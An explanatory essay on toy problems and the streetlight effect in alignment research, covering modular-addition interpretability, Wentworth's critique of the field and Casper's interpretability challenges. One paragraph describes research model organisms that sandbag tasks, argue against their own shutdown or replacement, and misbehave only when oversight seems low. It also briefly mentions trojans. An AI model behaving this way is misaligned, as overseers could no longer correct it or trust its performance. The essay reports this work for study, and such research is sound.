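# Toy Problems and the Streetlight Effect in AI Alignment Research

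## What are toy problems, and what is the streetlight effect?

A toy problem is a task or system that a researcher deliberately makes simpler than the one they ultimately care about. Alignment researchers usually care about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, but the toy may be a network many thousands of times smaller that only adds two numbers. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to search instead of where the answer is likely to be. Critics accuse alignment researchers of this habit and point to toy problems as evidence. Defenders reply that researchers use small, clean systems to develop the concepts and methods they later need for large ones.

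Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define alignment as an AI system's tendency to apply its abilities in ways that fit people's intentions, values or norms. The people who count may be the system's developer, its users or society at large, and this varies from case to case. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), scientists still largely lack an understanding of what goals or values, if any, frontier systems have, so much current work has the narrower aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Toy problems appeal to researchers partly because a small enough network can sometimes be understood completely, whereas nobody can yet determine a large model's goals from its internals.

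A neural network consists of simple connected units arranged in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Its parameters are the numbers, mostly connection strengths, that training adjusts. The training program measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Training from scratch starts with random parameters, while fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on new data.

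Most modern general-purpose AI models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Training can give a head a specialised function. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer in which a head in the first layer keeps track of the preceding token and a head in the second, called an induction head, uses that information. Together they continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Mary Smith" has appeared in a text and "Mary" appears again, the two heads make the model more likely to predict "Smith" next.

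### Kinds of toy

Physicists use toy models too. In Ernst Ising's model of a magnet, atoms interact only with their neighbours, yet the model reproduces the loss of magnetism above a critical temperature. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu (2026) applies the idea to AI with one change. Physicists can simplify their models but not the phenomena they study, while AI researchers can also design the data. The model and the data can therefore be simple independently of each other, which gives Liu four zones.

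| Zone | Data | Network | What Liu places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Simple | Much of machine-learning theory |
| 2 | Simple | Complex | Carefully controlled tasks for real large language models |
| 3 | Complex | Simple | The manner of traditional science: a simple model that could generate complex observations |
| 4 | Complex | Complex | Mainstream modern AI |

Liu calls everything outside Zone 4 a toy model, a definition broad enough to include a full-sized language model working on artificial puzzles. Liu also treats simplicity as a matter of degree, so the zones are better read as extremes with gradations between them than as separate categories.

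Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a very simple toy problem in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, from scratch, to add whole numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The dimensions they report imply that the network has about 200,000 parameters. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the team trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training questions but failed the others. Its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

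The team then worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number *a* as an angle on a circle by computing the sine and cosine of *wa*, where the frequency *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It combines the angles of the two inputs using the school trigonometry identities for cos(*x* + *y*) and sin(*x* + *y*). It then scores each candidate answer *c* using cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which peaks when *c* is the correct sum. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. The network sums waves of five frequencies, which reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Performance dropped to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, but improved slightly when they instead removed the other 95% of frequencies.

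Language models of one to four layers are a different kind of toy. They are trained on ordinary text and code, as large models are, and differ only in having fewer layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96). They belong in Zone 3 of Liu's scheme. Their inputs and outputs are readable text, with few steps between them, so complexity has less room to build up. Researchers first found the induction head in a model of this kind. Twelve such models are publicly available as a set, so a newcomer doesn't need to train one.

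Alignment researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biology to mean a model deliberately trained to show a specific unwanted behaviour so that it can be studied. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five, all built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. For each one, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the original model. One organism completes roughly 25–60% of a list of tasks and then stops. Another argues against shutting down or replacing an AI system and presents self-preservation as a practical concern. A third endorses arguments that contain an obvious fallacy. The unwanted behaviour appears only when the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, suggests that oversight is low. Every organism also has a control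 trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers, so a difference between the two should come from the unwanted behaviour and not from the subject matter.

Model organisms don't fit neatly into Liu's grid, though Zone 2 is the closest match. The underlying network is large and was trained on a vast mixture of text, and only the small, final portion of its training data is artificial. The organism is a toy because researchers deliberately introduced its fault, and people disagree about how closely such faults resemble those that arise unplanned.

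### Who can do this work

Frontier models are expensive to train, and the companies that own them seldom let outsiders examine their internals. Researchers can study toy problems without a large budget or a company's permission. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used fine-tuning to make misaligned models, and each run took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. The modular-addition network is far smaller, and three of the five people who reverse-engineered it gave their affiliation as "independent researcher". *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), another study of a one-layer network, thanks the organiser of an interpretability hackathon.

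Besides costing less, small systems are easier to understand than large ones, partly because the researcher controls the training data. Someone who wrote every example knows what the network could have learned from, and can change one part of the data and train again. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests whether a family of training procedures makes misalignment better or worse. This required a set of prompts and a yes-or-no test for each answer. The study used minimal datasets to induce "clear, controlled failure modes", including a model that confirms a user's wrong answers, rather than relying on misalignment that had arisen naturally.

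Toy problems also have known correct answers. For addition modulo 113, anyone can check all 12,769 sums. Researchers who build a model organism know which fault they put in it, so they can check whether a detection method finds it. They don't know in advance which faults a frontier model has, so if a method finds nothing wrong, they can't tell from that result whether the model has no faults or the method missed them.

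All of this makes toy problems pleasant to work on, but it gives no reason to think that studying them will lead to the answer.

### Looking where the light is

The streetlight effect is named after a joke. A policeman sees a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he dropped them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The earliest known printed version appeared in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924, with a two-dollar bill instead of keys, according to *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a post to a mailing list on American English.

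In the philosophy of science, the joke goes back to Abraham Kaplan's *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). Kaplan complained that philosophers were analysing an idealised logic of science and neglecting the reasoning that scientists actually use. He thought that "the principle of the drunkard's search" had also spoiled much work in the behavioural sciences. He paired it with the "law of the instrument", which says that a small boy given a hammer will find that everything he meets needs pounding. The linguist Noam Chomsky has told the joke as a neutral description of science, which can look only where there is light. Alignment researchers inherited both readings. John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with the joke and argues that most of the field has ended up working on problems because they are easy to study.

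The comparison is imperfect in an important way, because the drunk knows he lost his keys in the park, while alignment researchers don't know where their answer is and disagree about it. Anyone who accuses a colleague of streetlighting is therefore relying on a view of where the answer is that the colleague may not share.

Choosing where to search without that knowledge is a matter of research taste, the judgement researchers use to choose problems and experiments and to decide when to continue or stop. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this judgement in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which covers picking a problem and noticing which oddities deserve a closer look, and tactical taste, which includes designing an experiment that separates two hypotheses. Complaints about the streetlight effect are mostly about strategic taste. For example, a reader can admire the design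 of the modular-addition study and still wonder why safety researchers should study how a network adds.

Taste is hard to settle by appeal to experts, because experts only partly agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. They estimate that human researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, compared with 50% by chance. Even that figure comes after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only judgements held with strong confidence. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 60%. So taste can track something real, but two competent people can still sincerely prefer different proposals.

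### Selection and transfer

Discussions of the streetlight effect often conflate two claims: that researchers choose what to study based on how easy it is (the selection claim), and that results from toy problems do not carry over to large models (the transfer claim).

Wentworth makes the selection claim in his essay, but grants in parentheses that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One reviewer argued that much of what the essay calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, or how much progress the work can make. Someone who holds this view can accept that ease shapes the field but deny that anything has gone wrong.

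Liu reports a common criticism of toy models, that what works in them may fail in a real model or may work there for entirely different reasons. Liu describes a project on a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, which behaved oddly on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student saw the same odd behavior in a tiny network trained on points in a plane. The match proved little, because nobody could tell whether the same mechanism was at work, and the measurement from the toy model did not carry over. Liu advised going back to the full-sized network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class, so that the researchers could vary the complexity of the network and the data separately.

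Liu uses the term "interpolation" for moving from the toy system towards the real one, one feature at a time, and watching for the point where the behaviour changes. This is a sensible way to investigate whether findings from toy problems transfer to real systems, but it is not by itself evidence that they do. It also requires access to the large system, which many people who choose toy problems because they are cheap do not have.

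Whether researchers chose a toy problem because it was easy is a separate question from whether its results transfer to larger models. Suppose everyone who studied induction heads did so only because two-layer models take little compute to run. Large models might still contain induction heads, and researchers would have to look inside those models to find out. A researcher might also turn down several easier projects, choose a toy problem after long thought about what matters most for safety, and still find that the result disappears at scale.

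The two claims also require different evidence. Testing the selection claim means studying how researchers choose projects, which ones they abandon and what funders reward, while testing the transfer claim requires experiments on larger models. Successful transfer would answer only part of the critics' complaint, since a finding can hold in every large model tested and still have no bearing on whether those models are safe.

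## How can ease come to decide what researchers study?

*The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), by John Wentworth, describes two ways a field could drift towards easy problems, even though the researchers who work on them can usually explain why they matter. One concerns who stays in the field, and the other concerns how individual researchers think. Wentworth doesn't try to prove that the drift has happened, which he says would take hundreds of pages. He points to a series of his own and to a post by Nate Soares on plans that miss the hard parts of alignment. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", at which an AI system becomes generally capable, its alignment fails to generalise as well as its abilities, and many of its earlier safety properties break. Anyone who expects this will think that much of the work on today's models misses the point, but a reader can accept both of Wentworth's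 mechanisms without expecting it, and still be content with where the field has ended up.

### Who stays

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what an AI system knows even when its output is false. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has "toy but tangible outputs" and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

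Nobody in this story acts foolishly. Alice is right to stop, and the funders pay for what they can see because they can't easily measure how much Bob's work affects humanity's survival. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but the mechanism would work the same way if he had. When Alice leaves the field, it may well lose what she learned about why her problem is hard.

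If researchers who work on easy problems are more likely to continue than those who work on hard ones, their share of the field grows quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that 20% of the first group and 80% of the second continue after each round of funding. After two rounds, 2 researchers remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones.

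| Rounds completed | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 98% |

The ratio of researchers on easy problems to those on hard ones grows fourfold with every round, so the starting mix matters little. If 90 of the 100 newcomers had begun on hard problems, about 0.7 of them would remain after three rounds, compared with 5.1 of the ten who began on easy ones. The gap between the continuation rates matters much more. If the newcomers were split evenly and 60% of the hard group continued each round instead of 20%, 10.8 of its 50 members would remain after three rounds.

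A real field also takes in new people. If 50 more join each group every round, the totals settle at 250 people on easy problems and 62.5 on hard ones, which looks less extreme. But among people who have completed at least three rounds, 128 work on easy problems and 0.5 on hard ones. These experienced people are the most likely to supervise newcomers and review their grant applications.

These calculations leave out how important the problems are. In a field that looks like the last row of the table, the 50 abandoned problems may include all the ones that matter, or they may be dead ends that researchers were right to drop. This is why Wentworth concedes that the easy problems may be the right ones.

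He applies the same reasoning to ideas inside AI companies. A chief executive wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, but also needs a safety strategy. One prominent thinker's model implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. With a generous reading, the executive can interpret another thinker's model as permitting racing. The company adopts the second model, in a version that favors racing even more than the original. It is choosing for convenience more than for ease of research, so the streetlight comparison fits only loosely. This part of the essay met the least resistance, and a reviewer who rejected most of the rest agreed that labs have incentives to think alignment is easy.

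### Turning back from the hard part

Newcomers lean towards easy problems before anyone has had time to drop out, which selection can't explain. Wentworth illustrates this with a third character, Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect that anything had gone wrong, so researchers would have no failures to learn from and no trustworthy signal for training. Carol briefly wonders whether she could tackle the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this her first thought about the core of the problem, but she sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier within seconds.

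The researcher chooses the easier problem first and justifies it afterwards. She may introduce a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. (Wentworth has heard that a workshop on solving levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* at the first attempt very reliably produced this reaction.) She may say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problem. If someone argues her out of one reason, she finds another. Most often, though, Wentworth thinks she doesn't ask whether the easier problem helps, because the people around her act as if it does.

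However, some of Carol's excuses are also standard methods. The mathematician George Pólya advised students who were stuck on a problem to solve an easier related one first. So an observer can't tell whether Carol flinched just by seeing her work on a simplified version. A better sign would be whether she returns to the sensor problem after solving the simpler one. Wentworth's account also gives the accused no way to clear themselves, since any defence they offer may be another rationalisation. He acknowledges this and apologises for being unfair. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* called it "armchair psychologizing".

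The two models make different predictions. If selection is the main cause, newcomers should start on a wide range of problems, and the range should narrow as people leave. If flinching is the main cause, the range should be narrow within a few months of their arrival, before funders have judged anyone. Records of what people proposed when they entered the field, what they were working on two years later and why they changed would help show which cause matters more.

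They also call for different remedies. Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing good as efficiently as possible. He believes that typical members lack the technical knowledge to see where to start on the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc, and he would like people at that level to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. But one reviewer objected that he was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS has described the typical participant as a physics PhD or a technical professional. If well-trained physicists have already joined and the field is still as Wentworth describes it, a shortage of skill doesn't explain much.

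Someone who blames selection would change what funders and institutions reward. Commenters on the essay suggested higher pay for researchers whose results are slow to show, and workshops where people could present progress that conferences would not recognise. But a researcher who will produce something important in five years can look identical, for the first four, to one who never will. Funders would have to judge the person or the idea, and the *TASTE* study found that experienced researchers only partly agree on judgements of this kind.

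### When ease is a good reason

To choose a problem sensibly, researchers have to consider how likely they are to solve it. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of solving a problem worth 10 units and a 1% chance of solving one worth 100. The expected values are 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the easier problem is the better choice by a factor of five. The two would be equal if the harder problem were worth 500 units, or if the researcher had a 5% chance of solving it.

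Wentworth would dispute the figure of 10. He thinks most of the easy problems are not bottlenecks, meaning that humanity could solve them all and be in as much danger as before. On that view the easy problem is worth 0, and halving that still gives 0. The calculation is valid if solving part of alignment gives part of the benefit, but the two sides disagree about whether it does.

It also ignores how many people already work on each problem. Suppose 50 people work on the easy problem, and one more would raise the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%, adding 0.05 units. The first person to work on the hard problem would raise its chance from zero to 1%, adding a whole unit. Tractability can therefore justify the first people's choice of an easy problem, but not a field in which nearly everyone chooses one. Some theorists argue along these lines that the next researcher should do foundational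 work, even though they think the mainstream work is valuable.

A further difficulty for Wentworth is that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, published a list of them, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered with 27 points of disagreement. At least some of these theorists are wrong, and a researcher who commits to one list may spend years on an irrelevant problem. Many of the items also have to be turned into defined tasks before anyone can start work on them. For example, the complaint "We don't know what is going on inside these networks" might become the task of editing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. The defined task will nearly always be easier than the original problem.

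Leo Gao argued in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He thought expecting alignment to be different sets a very high standard. Wentworth answered that he could live with a large volume of poor work, but it bothers him that the poor work is also the work that spreads. The history of AI gives some reason to think a field can advance despite this. For a long time researchers looked down on simply making models bigger because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and a paper that measured how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out. The field advanced anyway, but people building language models could measure whether a bigger one predicted text better, whatever their colleagues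 thought. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of whether they are getting closer to a safe superintelligence.

In the same discussion, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He said that with about ten times as much time as the world seems to have, it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment. He thinks much of the work is poor, but that the pressures on the field are not too bad. He was far harsher about model organisms, which he called basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, though perhaps valuable for persuading the public and politicians. So his complaint is not that toy problems are small or simple. He half approves of the field that studies one-layer networks that add numbers, but not of the one that builds artificial faults into models with eight billion parameters.

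### Small steps and curiosity

Defenders of work under the streetlight conclude from the history of ChatGPT that hard problems are solved through chains of incremental results. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which was a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 was a version of the transformer, which kept an existing component called attention and dropped the older network around it. No single step looked like a solution to artificial intelligence. If the hard parts of alignment need insights far beyond anyone's reach, they argue, researchers have to start with problems they can solve now, accept that most of their work won't contribute to the eventual solution, and keep checking whether the hard parts have become tractable.

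That last condition is easy to forget, and a chain is much easier to recognise afterwards, when the failed attempts have been forgotten. Even people who make this argument concede that AI companies reached powerful models partly by stumbling on them, and that nobody is likely to stumble on a way to align superintelligence before superintelligence exists. Wentworth's test for an incremental result is whether it would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved and several other things had changed unpredictably. This is a reasonable test for a toy result, though people with different expectations about future AI will reach different answers.

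Another reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment*, who found much of it insightful, questioned the habit of working backwards from the goal. The reviewer argued that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if both are well enough developed, and that it may even be a mistake to define alignment by one large problem instead of by the scientific understanding it hopes to reach. If that is right, a researcher who spends a year studying how a tiny network adds, out of fascination, doesn't have to explain how the work relates to superintelligence. Curious people are also sometimes willing to stay confused for years, which Carol could not do. But the argument depends heavily on the researcher's taste. Bob is presumably curious about debate, but his funders can't tell from his curiosity whether he has good research taste.

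### Theory can be the easy option

Some experimentalists think the charge of choosing easy problems applies better to theorists. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals, decisions and agency, sometimes assumes an AI with infinite computing power, or one whose decision-making is strictly separated from the outside world. Those are toy models too, and they can be pleasant to work on. A newcomer can start speculating in an afternoon, without the drudgery of running experiments or the risk of an unwelcome result. Physicists can usually test a grand theory against observations. Where they can't, as in string theory, they have argued for decades about whether to continue.

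Ease may have influenced what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations, chose to study. As one commenter understands it, MIRI's leaders believed around 2012 that several problems had to be solved for AI to go well, and they concentrated on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire researchers for. The same commenter guessed that decision theory once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, but asked others to correct the figure. If this account is right, ease of hiring shaped the agenda even at MIRI, whose problems Wentworth's side regards as hard.

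Some theorists who are criticized for ignoring real networks reply that they deliberately avoid tying their ideas to language models, because they doubt that language models will be the systems that matter in the end. They may be right, but this choice leaves them with few ways to discover mistakes in their other ideas. With no data, they can work for a long time without learning whether they are making progress, and so can experimentalists who rely on a convenient benchmark.

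### What the counts show

There is little data on how safety research is distributed across topics. The broadest survey is *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an Arb Research project that covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its editors collected more than 2,000 links, kept about 700, and sorted them by research agenda. They list 57 papers and posts in a mixed category of attacks on current models, 44 on sparse coding (the approach behind sparse autoencoders), and 33 on reverse-engineering networks into circuits. They list ten on agent foundations and four on proving what a safety method would guarantee with unlimited resources.

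These numbers differ in the direction Wentworth would expect, but they count outputs. An experimental group may publish several papers in the time a theorist needs for one, so 44 against ten could reflect a much smaller difference in people or hours. The staffing figures are too rough to correct for this. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that between two and 20 full-time workers study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. Its estimate for the teams at AI companies that adjust models' behaviour through training is over 500 "in some sense".

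*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches each agenda to the problem it would affect if it succeeded, using a list of core safety problems drawn up by the researcher known as davidad. It puts 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. These counts don't show that specifying values is easy and corrigibility is hard, because both come from a list of hard problems. Any agenda with an ambitious enough aim can also be counted, since the matching assumes that it succeeds.

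The survey has a more serious limitation in the work it covers. Its editors spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They tried to include early work that is hard to evaluate, but say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can already write papers about. Wentworth accuses funders of applying the same filter. Such a survey would not record the months Alice spent learning why a problem is hard, or her departure. Even a complete and accurate survey could not show whether researchers had drifted into their problems or chosen them well.

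### Problems that a machine can score

AI agents now do a growing share of research, and they do best where a program can score the result automatically. This could draw research further towards easy problems. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a May 2026 post by a newcomer to the field, rates ten kinds of safety work on feedback (how easily the results can be verified) and economic incentive (how much AI companies gain by automating the work). Mechanistic interpretability gets five out of five for feedback, because researchers can change something inside a model and check its output. Model organisms, which are models deliberately given known faults, get four. Agent foundations gets one for feedback and one for economic incentive. The post makes clear that these scores are one person's educated guesses.

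A more elaborate forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, rates five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research on seven factors, combining its author's ratings with those of three AI models. Alignment theory ranks last of the ten, scoring 4.04 out of 10 for how readily automation could speed it up. Its score would be far lower without a perfect mark for needing labour instead of computing power. On feedback quality it scores 1.38, against 3.88 for interpretability and 9.12 for making training more efficient. The first post describes interpretability as having excellent feedback, while this forecast gives it a mediocre score. In the first post, interpretability mainly meant methods for steering a model, where success is visible at once. It is much harder to score whether someone has correctly explained what a network is doing.

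Both forecasts put theory at or near the bottom, and the selection model suggests that this could leave more researchers on easy problems. An agent that runs fifty experiments overnight greatly helps Bob, whose experiments have scores, but perhaps does little for Alice, who didn't know what to try. If the extra output from researchers like Bob raised the continuation rate on easy problems in the earlier example from 80% to 90%, about 36 people would remain on them after three rounds instead of 26, while the number on hard problems would still be 0.4.

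People may react in the opposite direction, though. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* is by someone who loves interpretability but is leaning towards governance, evaluations and building organisations, partly because they look less likely to be automated first. If many people reason this way, human researchers could move away from scorable problems while the field's total output, most of it from machines, moves towards them. One commenter on the post expects no such split, because the same general ability to explore open questions would automate every area at about the same time. Another thinks the parts of alignment that are hardest to automate are also the most important, with the possible exception of reverse-engineering whole networks. If so, the work left to humans would become more important even as their share of the total fell.

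*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends turning more safety problems into "numbers-go-up" science, so that agents can work on them. Its suggestions include more model organisms, new experiments for testing methods of oversight, and simulated environments in which one team attacks and another defends. This is an attempt to make important problems easier to study, and it could work where people have done the conceptual work first. For instance, once researchers have agreed on what counts as a good explanation of a network, agents can search for explanations that meet the definition. But agents could raise their scores without making progress on the underlying problem. An agent that looks for the fault in a model organism is scored on finding the one researchers planted, and it could improve at this without getting better at finding faults that nobody planted.

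## Are toy tasks easy in a way that makes success uninformative?

A researcher can have a good reason to start with an easy problem and still learn little from solving it. In a series of posts in early 2023, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made this complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Later that year, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he described much of the field's progress as "streetlight interpretability" because researchers had often hand-picked the models and tasks. He wanted tools that could find faults that ordinary testing misses, such as trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

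His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers chose their toy tasks without explaining why those tasks matter for safety.
2. The tasks have solutions so simple that a person can guess what the network might be doing.
3. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so dangerous failures in advanced systems will probably not have such simple mechanisms.
4. Success on toy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find those failures.

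In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Casper argued that success on a task is weak evidence when the solution is guessable. He divided mechanistic interpretability into coming up with a hypothesis about what a network computes and testing that hypothesis. He thought researchers were making progress on testing, but coming up with hypotheses seemed to him about as hard as getting a computer to write a program from a description or from examples of what the program should do. On a toy task, a person supplies the hypothesis from general knowledge, so researchers avoid the harder job. This approach also depends on skilled human labour, and larger networks need more of it.

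Part of the complaint about how researchers choose tasks is that selective reporting can make a weak method look reliable. If a method can explain 10% of tasks, a team that tries ten has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the team reports only a success, readers can't tell the method from one that nearly always works. Casper asked researchers to report how they had picked their tasks, though he didn't show that anyone had reported selectively.

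A narrow task can also make a real language model's ability look simpler than it is. One well-known study explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a parcel to". According to the explanation, the model discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. Casper wrote a sentence in which the correct answer was a name that occurs twice, and GPT-2 small still got it right. The explanation covered the model's behaviour on the study's own set of sentences, but not its full ability.

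Nanda and colleagues did give a safety reason for their modular-addition study, so the charge that researchers gave none is not quite fair to them. They pointed out that some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, can appear suddenly as models grow, and they hoped to find measurements that would change gradually beforehand. They found two for their own network, both based on removing particular frequencies from its computation. Their reason supports studying grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy, but not choosing addition as the task. Nanda has since said that he chose well partly by accident, because people already cared about grokking and a small network on a clean task was unusually easy to interpret.

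### How the network adds

The modular-addition network is a good test of whether people can guess a toy solution, because its task could hardly be simpler. The network combines the angles of its two inputs with these identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

An ordinary 12-hour clock is enough to see how they help. Each hour is 30°, so the number 4 sits at 120° and the number 10 at 300°. The cosine and sine of 120° are −0.5 and 0.87, and those of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87. To add 4 and 10, put these values into the identities:

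cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(0.5) − (0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 0.5

sine of the sum = (0.87)(0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.87) ≈ 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is 2 o'clock. This is correct, since 4 + 10 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2, but no step in the calculation produced 14 or subtracted 12. The subtraction is unnecessary because a hand that has turned 420° points the same way as one that has turned 60°.

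Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. When the sum is 2 on the 12-hour clock, 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighboring hours are only about 3.2° apart. With a single hand that moves one hour for each unit added, the correct answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network's five frequencies act as hands that move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours for each unit added. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 in total and the number next to it about −2.

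Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the network's parameters. The final step, from 512 internal units to 113 possible answers, amounts to a table of 57,856 numbers. They could rebuild this table with less than 0.55% error from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

### Could someone have guessed it?

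A person asked to program this task would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too large. The network uses a different algorithm, which Nanda has called unexpected. He found it by reverse-engineering the network, whose internal activity rises and falls periodically as the input numbers change. Casper's claim is correct if it means that the task has a simple solution, but much less convincing if it means that a person could have said how the network works without looking inside.

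Some people think the algorithm should have been less of a surprise. Someone who was asked to imagine solving the problem as a transformer reportedly came up with it independently. One mathematician argued that the algorithm is natural given how the network receives its input. The number 57, for example, is represented as a long list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for 57. Adding numbers in this format is called a convolution, and the standard way to simplify a convolution is to rewrite the lists as sums of waves. A commenter replied that this explanation came more than nine months after the discovery, and that predicting the algorithm beforehand would have been more impressive.

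Even a correct guess would not have shown how other networks add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that small changes in a network's settings or starting parameters can lead it to a different algorithm on the same training data. Some networks use the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others use a less intuitive one called the Pizza, several methods in parallel, or something more complicated. So researchers have to examine the inside of each network, even for addition. This complicates Casper's argument, because it makes toy solutions harder to guess, but it also limits how much explaining one small network can tell researchers about similar ones.

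Small networks can also be hard to understand. In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had failed to understand simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. With no hidden layer between the pixels and the answer, the team could see which pixels counted for or against each digit. With just one hidden layer, the team could not make sense of the neurons and eventually moved on to language models. Since an experienced team can fail to explain a toy network, explaining one is at least some evidence that a method works. But this also strengthens Casper's complaint about selection, because the networks that become famous are the ones that people managed to explain.

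### Networks with secret rules

Casper tried to remove the selection problem by choosing the tasks himself. In February 2023 he invented two rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and published the networks without the rules. Entrants had to recover the rules and explain how the networks worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn started on the challenges at a hackathon and solved both, the second with a reservation. They spent about 24 working hours on the basic solution to each, plus a few more days on tests and writing up.

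One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups with about 96% accuracy on unseen images. Its secret rule compared each image with one particular picture of a 1, adding up the differences in brightness pixel by pixel. Images with a very small or very large total went into one group, and the rest went into the other.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at the 200 neurons just before the output. When they plotted the neurons' activity in two dimensions, the images lay along the two arms of a V, with the middle group at its corner. They concluded that 48 neurons detected images resembling the 1, 31 detected images resembling its photographic negative, and 121 did nothing useful. They then replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on another image, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if their explanation was right. About 93–94% of the network's labels stayed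 the same.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regretted publishing the picture of the 1 as a hint, because it let one person find the rule by playing with the network without looking inside. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

The other network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers, *x* and *y*, between 0 and 112 and answered 0 or 1. A short program determined the correct answer by keeping a running total and checking whether it ended up negative. One step added 3 if *x*² was less than 200√*y*, and another used the remainder after dividing by eight. Casper trained the network on half of all possible pairs, and it got 97% of the other half right.

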